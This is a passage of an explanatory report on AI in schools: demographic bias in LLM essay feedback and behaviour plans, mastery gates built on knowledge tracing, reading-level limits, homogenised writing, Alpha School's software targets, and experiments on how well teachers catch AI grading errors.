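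The researchers chose these comments to illustrate the word lists, and some of the contrasting examples come from different models. The comments are not matched replies to the same passage, so the evidence for a pattern comes from the totals.

### What a word count can and can't show

The experiment shows that describing the child to the software changes its comments on average, but we can't tell from word counts whether a particular comment was right. A child who wrote "tecnology" needed the correction, and "formal" could appear in good advice or in a fussy remark. Comments for English learners also used "argument", "evidence" and "reasoning" less often. That suggests corrections replaced comments on ideas, but to confirm it, someone would have to read each comment and judge what the child was supposed to do in response.

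The percentages are also biased upward. The researchers picked words because they were common in the comments for a given description of the child, then measured how common those words were in the same comments. Some rise was almost certain, so only its size is informative.

When the researchers analysed the two essay topics separately, 63–72% of the top words for learning needs and motivation were the same for both topics, compared with only 24–38% for race and gender. The researchers say many of the words that didn't match were near-synonyms. Even so, the findings on race and gender probably depend more on what the child is writing about.

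*Feedback or Filtering?*, a small qualitative study presented in March 2026, found a similar shift. Three models scored 652 short texts by adolescents and explained each score. When the prompts included information about the writers, the explanations moved from emotional insight towards grammar and structure, and the scores went up. Those prompts gave several details at once, including race, gender identity and an invented religion, so nobody can tell which one mattered.

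No pupils received the feedback in *Marked Pedagogies*, so its effect on learning is unknown. Tanya Baker, who directs the National Writing Project, an American nonprofit, told The Hechinger Report that she worried Black and Hispanic students might not be "pushed to learn" to write better. Her fear is reasonable, since students can't act on advice they never get. But their teachers may cover evidence and argument in class, and some English learners need more help with grammar.

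### Do newer models do the same?

The newest of the four models came out in 2024, and Sparks notes that the study did not include the models that were current when its results appeared. Products such as MagicSchool have commonly run on models like these, so the results may still describe what some schools use. Nobody appears to have repeated the whole experiment on the latest models, but three studies of newer models come close to doing so.

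The nearest study is *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics* (Du, Borchers and Cukurova, 2025), which tested six models' feedback on 600 student essays. The prompt described the writer as John from a boys' school, Emily from a girls' school or Alex from a mixed school. The researchers converted each reply into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how far apart the replies were. Gender made a large difference with Llama 3 8B, a medium one with GPT-4o mini and a small one with GPT-5 mini. It made no detectable difference with Gemini 2.5 Pro or two DeepSeek models.

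Gender was harder to keep out of the feedback when it appeared in the essay itself. When Du and colleagues changed male words to female ones, such as "cowboys" to "cowgirls", the feedback from all six models shifted. Some of that shift could come from comments repeating the new words, although changing female words to male ones produced no clear shift.

The distance between two replies also doesn't show which is better. Du and colleagues argue that boys got more freedom to choose how to revise, but their numbers support this only weakly. On their measure of language that leaves choices to the writer, GPT-4o mini's comments scored 28.0 for boys, 27.1 for girls and 25.5 for Alex.

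*EduFair-Bench* (Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues, 2026) tested five models as tutors in eighth- and ninth-grade maths and science, with another program playing the student. It compared, for instance, how often the tutor broke a problem into steps or corrected a mistake without discouraging the student. On its scale for comparing two groups of students, 0 means neither group tended to get better tutoring, and 1 means one group did better whenever the two differed. The largest gaps were in physics, where the average gap between native and non-native English speakers was 0.21 for GPT-5 mini and 0.28 for a larger DeepSeek model.

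These averages ignore direction, so they show that the tutoring differed but not who got the worse version. For the same reason, chance alone pushes them above zero, especially for GPT-5 mini, which the researchers tested on only 150 physics questions. Still, more capable models were not reliably fairer. Training a model to teach better did not solve the problem either. A version of the Qwen model trained this way had larger first-language gaps than the original in all three subjects.

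*Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on school counselling questions about invented students, such as which kind of college to recommend. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed the least bias, while Grok 4.1 Fast favoured affluent students over poor ones most strongly. Because the models only chose among four answers to each question, the results don't show how GPT-5.2 would comment on an essay.

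The newer studies suggest that the problem has shrunk in some models but persists in others. A school can't assume that a tool is safe just because it runs on a recent model.

### Names and other hints

A child's name alone may change the feedback. Tan, Phalen and Demszky also tried names such as Lakisha, Juan and Emily without any other description. Names common among Black Americans led to feedback with more words from the "Black" list, but the effects of names were generally smaller, less consistent and noisier than those of explicit labels.

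Zhao and colleagues found that models also differ in how they react to names. GPT-5 mini reacted less to names than to explicit descriptions. Llama 3.1 8B barely reacted to explicit descriptions but reached 0.21 in one comparison between names that suggested different genders and ethnicities.

Removing a child's name doesn't remove every clue to their background. As noted earlier, GPT-4o could partly infer a writer's first language from an essay, and a child's interests may also be a clue. *Racist or just biased?* (2024) describes a test in which the score and the reading level of the feedback changed depending on whether the student mentioned liking rap or classical music. Its writers first concluded that the AI was racist, then wondered whether they were seeing what they expected. In another of their tests, GPT-3.5 gave higher scores to a student described as Black but lower ones to a student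 from an "inner-city school", so the bias didn't always go in the same direction.

### Behaviour plans for Annie, Lakeesha and Kareem

Names also seemed to matter when Common Sense Media (2025) tested AI assistants for teachers. Its researchers asked MagicSchool and Google's Gemini for a plan to help a student who struggled with reading and behaved aggressively. They ran the same prompt 50 times with names typical of White students and 50 times with names typical of Black students, according to Chalkbeat's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans* (2025).

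Gemini's plan for Annie recommended consistent positive reinforcement and calm responses that would not escalate the situation. Lakeesha's plan called for "immediate" responses to aggression. Kareem's plan included setting clear expectations and teaching replacement behaviours, but not positive reinforcement. Across the sample, plans for Black-coded names were more punitive.

MagicSchool and Google said they could not reproduce the results. They have an interest in saying so, but AI products change often, so a later test may not use the same model. Google nevertheless switched off the shortcut that offered these plans while it investigated. MagicSchool said it already tells teachers not to enter students' names.

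In *Are AI Teacher Assistants Reliable?* (Prothero, 2025), Robbie Torney, who leads Common Sense Media's AI work, said the individual plans for Black-coded names looked "pretty good". He saw the differences only when he compared the two full sets.

An invented example shows why a teacher would miss them. Suppose 80% of plans for White-coded names recommend praise, compared with 60% of plans for Black-coded names. A teacher reads Kareem's plan and sees no praise in it. She can't conclude much from that, because one in five plans for White-coded names would lack it too. If she requests five plans for each group in a year, she can expect praise in four of the plans for White-coded names and three of those for Black-coded names, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 50 plans in each group, she would expect 40 and 30, and chance would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the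 time.

Her real task is harder than this, because her students behave differently and she would expect their plans to differ. She never sees the plan that Kareem would have got under another name, or the comments an essay would have got if its writer had been described differently. Tan, Phalen and Demszky needed about 300 essays per description before their word lists stabilized, even though they used the same essays for every description. A teacher can judge whether a single comment suits the essay, but detecting bias takes paired tests on many essays.

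### Good teachers adapt too

Teachers can have good reasons to comment differently on different children's work. A teacher might begin with encouragement because a girl gave up after her last set of corrections, or mention a boy's family because he wrote about them. Tan (2026), in *The Linguistic Biases in Personalized Automated Writing Feedback*, accepts that good teaching often responds to a child's identity and history. She objects that the models applied the same pattern to everyone with a given label, whereas a teacher decides case by case, from knowledge of the child.

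*Marked Pedagogies* cites research in which teachers, especially White teachers, gave minority students too much praise and too little criticism, partly because they feared appearing racist. The models probably learned this pattern from human writing. *Marked Pedagogies* did not have teachers comment on the essays the models were given, so it can't show whether the software was more biased than teachers would have been.

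The more useful distinction is between adapting feedback to a child's work and adapting it to the child's category. Katrina Sacurom, a fifth-grade teacher in Texas who built her own AI writing coach, told Sparks that she might tell it that a student usually writes one to three sentences and that the goal is four or five. Unlike the label "low achiever," this describes what the child does now and what she should work toward next.

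Some evidence suggests that specific information reduces bias. When Adamczyk and colleagues gave the models little or no concrete information about a student, adding a label such as "low-income" or "Asian" moved the answers by an average of 0.19 points on a four-point scale. With grades and attendance figures, the average was 0.07, though one DeepSeek model did not improve. The models in *Marked Pedagogies* had the whole essay and still changed their comments when given a label. The label may still have mattered because an essay has many faults a comment could mention, whereas a grade average largely determines which college to recommend.

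Teachers also seem better than models at adapting their feedback as a piece of writing develops. *Evaluating Feedback Focus and Pedagogical Adaptivity in LLM-Generated Feedback on Student Writing* (2026) compared six models' comments on successive drafts with a teacher's. The teacher significantly changed the frequency of five types of feedback between drafts, while the best model did so for three types and some models for none. The students were taking dedicated writing courses, so the result may not apply to an ordinary school class.

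A label such as "English learner" is usually either redundant or misleading. The software can find verb errors in a child's essay without knowing that she is learning English, and if her verbs are fine, the label is a reason to look for a problem she doesn't have. The exception is information that can't be found in the essay, such as how hard the child finds it to read the feedback.

### A child with dyslexia

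Suppose a thirteen-year-old boy with dyslexia argues that his school should require community service, because his cousin volunteered and became kinder. He has misspelled nine words. Reading is slow and tiring for him, and a 150-word comment might use up the effort he needs for revising, so he has a good reason to want a shorter one.

The software could shorten it in two ways:

- "Great start! Let's split your second sentence and fix the spelling."
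- "Your cousin is one example. What would convince someone who hated volunteering?"

Both are short and easy to read, but only the second asks him to improve his argument. The first resembles the comments that Tan, Phalen and Demszky found when the software was told a student had a "learning disability", which tended to use words such as "shorter" and "easier". That label covers many conditions and doesn't specify what this boy finds difficult, so the software had little besides a stereotype on which to base its feedback.

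His spelling still matters. The teacher could pick one pattern behind several of the mistakes and deal with it separately, or leave spelling until the final draft. She could also have the software read the comment aloud. She can do any of this without asking him an easier question about his evidence.

Torney makes a similar point about reading. He told Prothero that struggling readers sometimes benefit from simplified texts, but that a child who gets only easier texts for a year won't progress towards grade level. Simplifying the sentences does less harm in a comment on an essay than in a reading lesson, and the harm in a comment comes from simplifying the thinking.

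Common Sense Media's *AI Teacher Assistants* advises teachers to tell these tools about students' learning needs, but not to use them for behaviour plans or the formal education plans of disabled students. Its advice on learning needs is sound if the teacher describes the need without naming the student's category. For this boy, she could write, "Use no more than 30 words. Raise one point about the argument, at the level you would expect of any eighth-grader." She can then check the reply by asking whether a classmate with the same weak evidence would have to do the same thinking to fix it.

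## When software limits what a child may attempt

A limit is a restriction that software places on what a child may read, attempt or learn next. Teachers set limits too, for instance when they hold back long division until a child can subtract. An adaptive program may set them many times a day, often without telling the child or her teacher. Limits take three main forms:

- A gate stops a child from starting a new topic until her score or estimated skill reaches a threshold.
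- A ceiling keeps her to texts or tasks at the level the software has assigned her.
- Narrowing happens when comments or scores keep rewarding one safe form of writing, so that she stops trying others.

A child can get past a gate by doing well on her current work. Doing well may not raise a ceiling, because she never gets the harder text that would show she can read it. Narrowing discourages some kinds of work without forbidding them. The girl writing about school start times is free to write as a tired bus driver, but if the software marks down every essay without a thesis and three reasons, she will probably stop trying it. A recommendation, like those from Singapore's Adaptive Learning System, is a limit only if the child has no practical way to choose something else.

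### How a program decides that a child has learned a skill

A program can't observe whether a child understands how to add fractions. It records right and wrong answers, and she can get a question right by luck or wrong by carelessness. Many adaptive programs therefore use knowledge tracing, which re-estimates after every answer how likely she is to have the skill. Albert Corbett and John Anderson introduced the classic version, Bayesian knowledge tracing, in 1994. *One Mastery Threshold Does Not Fit All Knowledge Tracing Models* (Meng, Zhang and Lin, 2026) reports that programs using it often let a child move on when the estimate reaches 0.95.

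The classic version needs four numbers for each skill:

- the prior, which is the chance that a child has the skill before the first question
- the learning rate, which is the chance that a child without the skill picks it up while working on one question
- the guess rate, which is the chance of a right answer without the skill
- the slip rate, which is the chance of a wrong answer despite having the skill

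If K is the current estimate, the program updates it in two steps. It first takes account of the answer:

after a right answer: K′ = K × (1 − slip) ÷ [K × (1 − slip) + (1 − K) × guess]

after a wrong answer: K′ = K × slip ÷ [K × slip + (1 − K) × (1 − guess)]

It then allows for the chance that she learned something from the question:

new K = K′ + (1 − K′) × learning rate

Suppose the prior is 0.30, the learning rate 0.10, the guess rate 0.20 and the slip rate 0.10. Before the first question, the chance that a child has the skill and answers correctly is 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.27. The chance that she lacks it and guesses correctly is 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.14. If she gets the question right, K′ is 0.27 ÷ (0.27 + 0.14), or 0.66, and the allowance for learning raises it to 0.69.

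The child needs two more right answers to pass the gate. But suppose the program marks her correct third answer wrong because she typed "1/2" where it expected "2/4", or because its speech recognition got her words wrong.

| After question | All answers marked right | Third answer marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.98 (gate opens) | 0.63 |
| 4 | | 0.90 |
| 5 | | 0.98 (gate opens) |

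Because of the mistake, she has to answer two extra questions, which is a minor nuisance if it happens once. If the program rejects "1/2" every time, she could be stuck for much longer.

### When the model does not fit the child

The four numbers usually describe typical pupils, and they can be badly wrong for a particular child. A girl who studied fractions at her last school still starts at 0.30 and has to answer at least three questions on every skill. Over 40 skills, that is at least 120 questions about things she already knew.

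A boy with dyslexia might know how to add fractions but misread one question in four. His chance of getting the first three right is 0.75³, or 42%, compared with 73% for a child who slips as often as the model assumes. The program treats each misreading as evidence that he can't add fractions, so it gives him more fractions to add even though his difficulty is reading the questions.

The model can also move a child on too soon. On true-or-false questions, a child who knows nothing has a 50% chance of guessing each answer correctly and a 12.5% chance of getting three in a row. With a guess rate of 0.20, the chance of three in a row would be under 1%. After three right answers, a program using the correct guess rate of 0.50 would estimate the probability that she knows the skill at only 0.81 and would not let her move on, but one that still assumes 0.20 would estimate it at 0.98 and let her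 through.

Tschiatschek, Knobelsdorf and Singla (2022), in *Equity and Fairness of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing*, define an equitable tutoring system as one that brings each student to the most knowledge possible in the least time. They show that lesson sequences based on the classic model, or on a neural-network version, can fail to meet this standard. They propose instead a model that adjusts its parameters to each student as she works.

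### The same threshold can mean very different things

Neural-network models typically predict whether a child will get the next answer right, not whether she has the skill. In the fractions example, a child who has the skill still slips 10% of the time, so even a perfect model would put her chance of answering correctly at 0.90. A gate that required a predicted chance of 0.95 would never open for her.

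Meng and colleagues tested how much this matters by applying 12 thresholds to six models, using old records from four collections, two of them from school maths practice in the United States and Taiwan. With a threshold of 0.80, the classic model would have let American middle-school pupils move on from a skill in 89% of cases, and one neural model in only 11%. A company that updated its model but kept its old threshold could therefore hold back most of a class without anyone at the school changing a setting.

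Neither result is obviously right. The classic model let pupils through after an average of 1.4 questions, which is very little evidence of mastery. It also predicted answers poorly. Given a right and a wrong answer from the American records, it rated the right one as more likely to be correct only 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Pupils who passed the neural model's stricter gate did better on their next few questions than those who passed a looser one, but that may be because only the strongest pupils got through.

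In the most unequal case, pupils with the best past records passed the gate 3.26 times as often as those with the worst. Part of that gap is legitimate, since a gate should let fewer children through from a group where fewer have learned the skill. The records can't show how many weaker pupils had learned it but had not yet been let through.

### The case for making a child wait

The idea behind gates is older than the software. In 1968 Benjamin Bloom proposed mastery learning. A class studies a unit and takes a quiz, and pupils who don't reach a high standard get more teaching and a second quiz. Mastery learning makes most sense in subjects where topics build on one another. A child who doesn't see that 1/2 equals 2/4 will struggle to add 1/2 and 1/4, even with a lot of practice.

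Mastery learning has a good record overall. The Education Endowment Foundation's *Mastery learning*, a British research guide for schools, credits it with five months of extra progress over a year, but describes the evidence as limited. Evidence for Learning's *Mastery learning*, its Australian counterpart, gives the same average and reports larger effects in primary schools and in maths. In 1990, Chen-Lin Kulik, James Kulik and Robert Bangert-Drowns pooled more than 100 controlled studies and found that pupils in mastery programs scored about half a standard deviation higher on exams, and that weaker pupils seemed to gain most.

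Slavin (1987) was much more sceptical. Reviewing studies that lasted at least four weeks, he found essentially no benefit on standardised tests. The gains appeared on tests that the experimenters had written to match what they taught, so mastery classes may simply have learned those objectives more thoroughly. Slavin also pointed out that quick learners have to wait while the teacher goes back over a unit. Software largely removes that wait because each child can go at her own pace.

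But software often omits the extra teaching. In Bloom's design, a child who fails the quiz gets a new explanation, whereas a simple gate gives her more questions like the ones she got wrong. Evidence for Learning stresses that slower pupils need additional support and notes that many of the most successful programs had pupils working together, but a child alone at a screen may get neither.

The most direct test of a software gate is a randomised experiment by Jeffrey Matayoshi and others (2025) in ALEKS, the adaptive maths program. As Meng and colleagues describe it, a stricter mastery rule modestly improved how much students remembered, although the effect varied between students and subjects. Making a child wait can therefore help her, but the case for it is much stronger when someone teaches her in the meantime.

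### Reading levels

Limits on what a child may attempt are most familiar in reading. AFT's *Leveling Up Reading Instruction* explains that, under instructional-level theory, a child learns best from texts in which she can already read 90–95% of the words accurately and understand at least 75% of the content. Schools have long sorted books into colour-coded bins this way. A digital library can apply the theory more strictly by hiding every book above a child's level. If the program misheard her reading, it will hide books she could have managed.

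The evidence for keeping children to their level is weak, at least when a teacher is there to help. In *An Exploration of Text Difficulty and Knowledge Support on Adolescents' Comprehension*, Lupo, Tortorelli and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 293 ninth-graders, within each class, to easy or challenging versions of the same texts. According to Reading Rockets, an American site on teaching reading, only a small group of very weak readers, many of them English learners, benefited from the easier versions. So a limit on difficulty could help a few pupils in such a class and hold back several others with similar reading scores.

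The reading researcher Timothy Shanahan wants schools to stop using reading levels for teaching. In an interview with The Hechinger Report, he proposed that all children in a class learn to read the same grade-level text, with more support for those who need it. He doesn't think harder books are enough by themselves. Shanahan on Literacy's *New Evidence on Teaching Reading at Frustration Levels* discusses an experiment in which weaker readers read difficult texts with a stronger partner, and treats the partner as essential to the method.

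Education Next's *The Right Reading Level—or the Right Reading Challenge?* objects that Shanahan seems to define levelled texts by a single system, Fountas & Pinnell, which critics had already discredited. The objection is reasonable because evidence against one way of measuring levels doesn't show that every attempt to match children with books is useless. A child reading at bedtime with no one to help her may well prefer an easier book, but she may happily read well above her level if the book is about sharks and she already knows the vocabulary.

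### Work from an earlier grade

When maths software limits what a child may attempt, it often does so by assigning work from earlier grades. For example, a program tests a sixth-grader, finds that she is at a fourth-grade level and gives her fourth-grade exercises.

The influential *Accelerate, Don't Remediate* (2021), by the American education nonprofit TNTP and the maths program Zearn, argues against this. It compared pupils who had started from similar points on Zearn. Some began with their own grade's work and got help with earlier topics when they needed it, while others went back to earlier material first. The first group completed 27% more grade-level lessons. However, children who spend weeks on earlier material have less time for grade-level lessons, so the design almost guaranteed some difference. The study also did not assign pupils at random, and Zearn was assessing its own product.

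The best evidence on the other side comes from Delhi. In *Disrupting Education?* (2019), Karthik Muralidharan, Abhijeet Singh and Alejandro Ganimian used a lottery to offer some of 619 pupils free places at after-school centres. Those who attended spent half of each session on a program called Mindspark and half in a small group with a teaching assistant. Mindspark set work at the level each child had reached, which for the average sixth-grader was about two and a half years below grade level in maths. After four and a half months, lottery winners were ahead of the others by 0.37 standard deviations in maths and 0.23 in Hindi.

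These findings are compatible. A child one topic behind can often learn that topic on the way to this year's work, but a child three years behind may get nothing from a lesson she can't follow. Mindspark also gave pupils harder work as they improved, so a low starting level did not limit what they could do later.

### Do AI comments make children's writing more alike?

Narrowing is harder to measure than the other limits because nobody sets a threshold for it. The range of comments that software makes is a sensible place to start. In *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026), Tan, Nam and their Stanford colleagues, whose earlier work tested the effect of describing the child, compared six language models with 61 experienced teachers. The teachers had written 3,021 comments on 448 middle- and high-school essays, and the models commented on the same essays.

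The models' comments shared 45–98% more short runs of words with one another than the teachers' did, depending on the model, and were 27–50% more alike in meaning. They also required less thinking. About 73% of them were requests for a mechanical fix, such as correcting a spelling, compared with 48% of the teachers' comments. When the researchers prompted the models for more variety, they mostly got new wording for the same kinds of request.

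This comparison is a little unfair because sixty-one people will naturally write more varied comments than one program, while a child usually has one English teacher, who may also repeat a few favourite remarks. Still, the remarks a popular program repeats, like a scoring engine's biases, reach far more children than one teacher's do.

Similar comments don't necessarily produce similar essays. In *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini rewrite 1,375 student essays rather than comment on them. Another model scored several features of each version from 1 to 5, including cohesion, or how well the parts connected. With the prompt "Please improve the following essay", cohesion rose from 2.09 to 4.07 in the least cohesive third of the essays and from 3.49 to 4.12 in the most cohesive third. The essays became more alike in cohesion because the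 weaker ones improved more, which few teachers would object to.

The results for originality are more worrying. The 34 essays with the most original structure fell from an average of 2.86 to 2.05. Some drop was likely, because essays chosen for very high scores tend to score lower on a second measurement, but the least original essays also moved up towards the middle. But when the researchers asked for stronger arguments and counterarguments, the rewritten essays differed more in depth of argument than the originals had. A model wrote all of these versions, so they show what happens to a text if the child lets software do the writing.

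Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Double-Edged Sword or Sharp Tool?*, come closest to measuring what children do with comments. They collected 57,954 drafts and revisions by 10,195 pupils at 120 schools. A model drafted the suggestions, and teachers checked them before pupils revised. Revised essays had a wider vocabulary and expressed a wider range of emotions, with slightly more joy and trust and slightly less anger and disgust. Nearly 99% of the suggestions about moral content came from the model with little or no change by a teacher.

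Those shifts were small, and Wang and colleagues didn't measure whether pupils' essays became more alike. The shifts are still a reason to read the comments on an angry essay carefully. A child writing about how her school ignored bullying may need her anger, and following a suggestion to end on a hopeful lesson would make her essay safer but less true.

The evidence that directly compares writers comes from adults. In a randomised experiment with 211 undergraduates, Contractor and Reyes (*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, 2026) let some use AI while they studied a topic and wrote about it. Their essays scored higher than those of students without AI and were no more similar to one another. Most of the students who used AI asked it to explain ideas, and fewer had it draft text. That fits *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), which found that people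 who used AI only for information or advice rated their writing about as creative and as much their own as people without AI did, while heavy users rated theirs lower on both.

AI comments should therefore narrow children's writing less than AI rewriting does, provided the children make the changes themselves. Weaker writers are probably most at risk, since they are more likely to copy AI text wholesale.

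### Targets at Alpha School

Alpha School, an American chain of private schools, lets software targets shape much of a child's day. Pupils learn academic subjects from apps for about two hours each morning and spend the rest of the day in workshops on skills such as public speaking. Adults called guides motivate them but leave the academic teaching to the software. Piper (2026), in *Why parents love a school with bogus numbers*, explains that each child gets work at her current level and is meant to finish it quickly to free up her day. Children who miss their benchmarks spend longer on the software, according to Scientific American. A missed target can therefore keep a child from her afternoon workshops.

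*'What if I told you this school had no teachers?'*, a CNN report by Serfaty, Gaudino and Robertson (2026), draws on documents from Alpha's campus in Brownsville, Texas, in the 2023–24 school year. About half a dozen families had raised concerns about the teaching and about the anxiety that the school's culture and AI-set targets were causing. Jessica Lopez, who withdrew her two daughters in 2024, complained that children worked punishing hours to meet those targets and lacked help from human teachers.

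A 2025 investigation by the magazine WIRED described a nine-year-old in Brownsville who got stuck on a multiplication lesson in IXL, a maths program, and had to keep repeating it. terryu's *Five Stories Buried in WIRED's Bombshell Alpha School Investigation* recounts that IXL told the magazine its software should not replace teachers. Repeating a lesson is a reasonable first response to mistakes, but after several failures the child most likely needs someone to show her what she is doing wrong.

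The questions may also be faulty. 404 Media's *'Students Are Being Treated Like Guinea Pigs'* reports that, according to leaked company documents, AI-generated lessons sometimes did "more harm than good". In WBUR's *Investigation finds faulty lesson plans and unhappy students* (2026), the 404 Media reporter described illogical multiple-choice questions. If a child has to answer such questions correctly to finish for the day, understanding the topic won't always help her.

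Alpha told WBUR that it "strongly disputes the inaccurate and misleading claims" about its technology, privacy practices and use of AI. It said it remained committed to research-backed education and children's well-being. The statement did not address particular lessons or questions.

Other parents are happy with the school. Some told CNN that they liked the personalised pace and the incentives. In an account on Alpha School's website, one family says that the software found gaps in their daughter's knowledge that her old school would have skipped, and that their son can work ahead whenever he likes. The school chose to publish that account, but it describes a real advantage, since the software sent the daughter back to what she had missed and did not limit how far ahead the son could go.

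The school's results don't settle the argument. *Wealthy parents pay $75,000 for Alpha's two-hour AI school day* (Arshad, 2026) cites internal data showing that 42% of pupils met Alpha's goal of learning maths and reading at twice the usual rate. A child can miss that goal and still have a good year, but a school should expect some children to feel like failures when most miss its target. Several states have rejected Alpha's applications to run publicly funded charter schools (The Texas Tribune, 2026), yet 2,600 public school pupils now use its software.

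### When a limit is support and when it is harm

Limits that software sets on what a child may attempt are easier to defend when they are visible, temporary and open to override by a person. Few parents would complain about a swimming teacher who keeps a child in the shallow end, because the child knows the rule, it ends when she can swim a length, and the teacher can lift it on the spot.

A child can't object to a limit she doesn't know about. The girl whose third fractions answer was wrongly marked wrong, or her teacher, needs to see that this answer kept her from moving on. But the whole class shouldn't be able to see who has which level, because Shanahan reports that high school students hate getting what they call the "stupid books". A limit can also do harm even when children know about it. Alpha's pupils knew their targets, and some of them were miserable about them.

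A temporary limit needs a way out that the child can reach. Most gates have one, though a child whose answers the software keeps misreading may not get through. A ceiling tends to stay in place, because a child who reads only easy texts gives the program no evidence that she could read harder ones. Offering her a harder text every week or two, with some help, would be an easy way to supply that evidence.

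The strongest objection to overrides is that people will use them badly. A child in a hurry will skip a topic she finds dull, and a kind teacher may wave through a pupil who has a real gap. The gate then no longer keeps children from moving on before they have mastered a topic, which is its purpose in mastery learning. But a school can limit the damage by asking the child a few questions on the skipped topic a week later. If she gets them wrong, she has lost a few days. Without an override, a child whom the model fits badly can lose far more time on work she could already do.

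Narrowing is the hardest limit to defend against because there is no setting to override. A teacher can still say in the rubric that a letter, a dialogue or an argument with an unexpected ending can earn full marks. She can also compare a few pupils' first drafts with their revisions and look for what has disappeared from every revision.

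## What teacher review catches and misses

A teacher can delete a bad comment or lift a bad limit only if she notices it. Schools and software companies often tell families that children are safe because a teacher checks what the AI produces. Lawmakers rely on the same assumption when they require human oversight of software that grades pupils. Researchers have only recently begun to test how well teachers catch the AI's errors.

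### Four conditions

Teacher review is effective if four conditions hold:

- The teacher sees the output.
- She can tell whether it is wrong.
- She is willing to overrule it, and her school or state allows her to.
- She acts before the output affects the child.

Any one of these conditions can fail even when the others are met. CyberScholar sends its comments straight to pupils, so even a careful teacher can't stop a bad one from reaching them. A teacher who asked an AI for Kareem's behaviour plan could read and rewrite it before using it, but she couldn't tell from that one plan that his name had influenced it.

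State tests often fail the last two conditions. New Jersey pupils took new tests in April and May 2026, and districts were due to receive the results on 18 September, according to NJ Spotlight News' *Fewer than half of NJ third graders meet reading standards* (2026). By then most of the children had a new teacher, who had not seen them write the year before and could not change the score. Setting new cut scores caused the delay, and the state expects to deliver the 2027 results by 30 June. The Massachusetts teacher who found the misscored essays met all four conditions, but she needed her district's help to get the scores changed.

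The share of errors that review catches is the product of four numbers:

share caught = sees × notices × overrules × acts in time

Suppose a teacher sees 90% of the software's errors, notices 70% of those, overrules 80% of the ones she notices, and does so in time for 90% of those. Because each percentage applies only to the errors remaining from the previous step, she catches 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 45%, of all the errors. More than half still reach children, even though she did fairly well at every step.

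Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking, can weaken the two middle steps. A teacher may accept a wrong score, or may not look for a problem because the software reported none.

### A wrong score of five out of ten

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a pupil's exercise in her own subject, a list showing which of its five answers were right, and a score of 5 out of 10 that someone had supposedly given it. The score was always wrong. In the harsh version, four answers were right and the work deserved 8, while in the lenient version only one was right and it deserved 2.

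The researchers told some teachers, chosen at random, that the 5 came from a colleague, and the others that it came from an AI grading system. The teachers then gave their own score. The table shows how far, on average, their scores were from the correct one. A teacher who left the 5 alone would be off by 3 points.

| Error in the suggested score | Correct score | Remaining error, "colleague" label | Remaining error, "AI" label |
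|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (677 teachers) | 8 | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Too lenient (662 teachers) | 2 | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

When a score was too harsh, teachers corrected less of the error if they thought the score came from AI. The estimated effect was 0.30 points after adjusting for differences between the teachers (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50). The study's main finding, that the remaining error was 22% larger under the AI label, is based on this estimate. Without the adjustment, the difference between the two averages is 0.20 points, or about 14%.

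An effect of 0.30 points is modest, equivalent to one extra teacher in ten leaving the whole three-point error in place. But if a school used such software for every assignment, the same pupils could lose marks repeatedly.

When the score was too lenient, the AI label made no significant difference, but it could have had an effect as large as in the harsh version, in either direction (confidence interval −0.63 to 0.41). A combined analysis of both versions did find that the label mattered more for harsh scores.

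The most worrying result, which has little to do with AI, is that teachers only partly corrected a wrong score of 5, no matter who had supposedly given it. Even with the list of right and wrong answers in front of them, they left about half of the error when the 5 was too harsh and more than 60% when it was too lenient. Some may have been generous, since a teacher might feel that a child with one right answer deserves a 3 or a 4. No group scored the same work without seeing a 5 first, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the suggested score from the teachers' own standards.

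#### Who deferred, and why

The AI label had a clear effect on harsh scores in four groups, adding between 0.44 and 0.53 points to the remaining error in each: teachers under 51, those with a master's degree or doctorate, humanities teachers, and those who rated their own technological skills highly. It had no clear effect among older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree, science and maths teachers, or those less confident with technology. The estimates for some of these groups overlap, so they don't justify choosing reviewers by age, but the results are a reason not to assume that a school's keenest users of AI will be the best at catching its mistakes.

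In Monash University's *AI blind spot*, Rigissa Megalokonomou attributes the effect to how teachers interpret a grader's strictness: "When it's being strict, people read that as competence." In the statistical analysis, teachers' ratings of the grader's ability accounted for about 73% of the effect, and their ratings of its responsibility for about 47%. The figures total more than 100% because the ratings overlap.

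This explanation is plausible but unproven. Teachers rated the grader after giving their own score, so a teacher who had left the 5 unchanged might have rated the grader highly to justify that decision. The ratings also don't fit the explanation well. Even in the harsh version, teachers on average thought the AI was less able than the colleague, though by a smaller margin than in the lenient version.

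The teachers' general scepticism about AI did not protect pupils. Their average willingness to let AI grade was −1.03 on a scale from −5 to 5. Most of those who wrote down their reservations worried that software would miss a child's circumstances, such as an illness or a learning difficulty. They might have been more alert to a score that ignored what they knew about a child, but this exercise came from a pupil they had never met.

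The experiment took a typical teacher about seven minutes, and no child received the scores. The list of right answers made the error much easier to find than it would be in an essay. Real marking could therefore go worse, especially when teachers are tired, although teachers without a list might think harder for themselves. The teachers who took part were about ten years older and more highly educated than Greek teachers generally.

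A larger experiment could fill some of these gaps. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali (2026), in *Teacher Biases and AI*, registered a plan for 3,000 teachers to mark real handwritten work. A third would have no AI, a third an ordinary chatbot, and a third an assistant the researchers had set up to be either fair or harsh. The group without AI would show how teachers mark without a suggested score.

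### Eleven teaching assistants in Michigan

Teachers reviewing AI comments have a harder job than those Greek teachers, because they have to compare each comment with a whole piece of writing. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* describes the FeedbackWriter trial, which recorded this work in detail. Eleven teaching assistants commented on essays by 354 students in an introductory economics course at the University of Michigan, so the trial didn't involve children.

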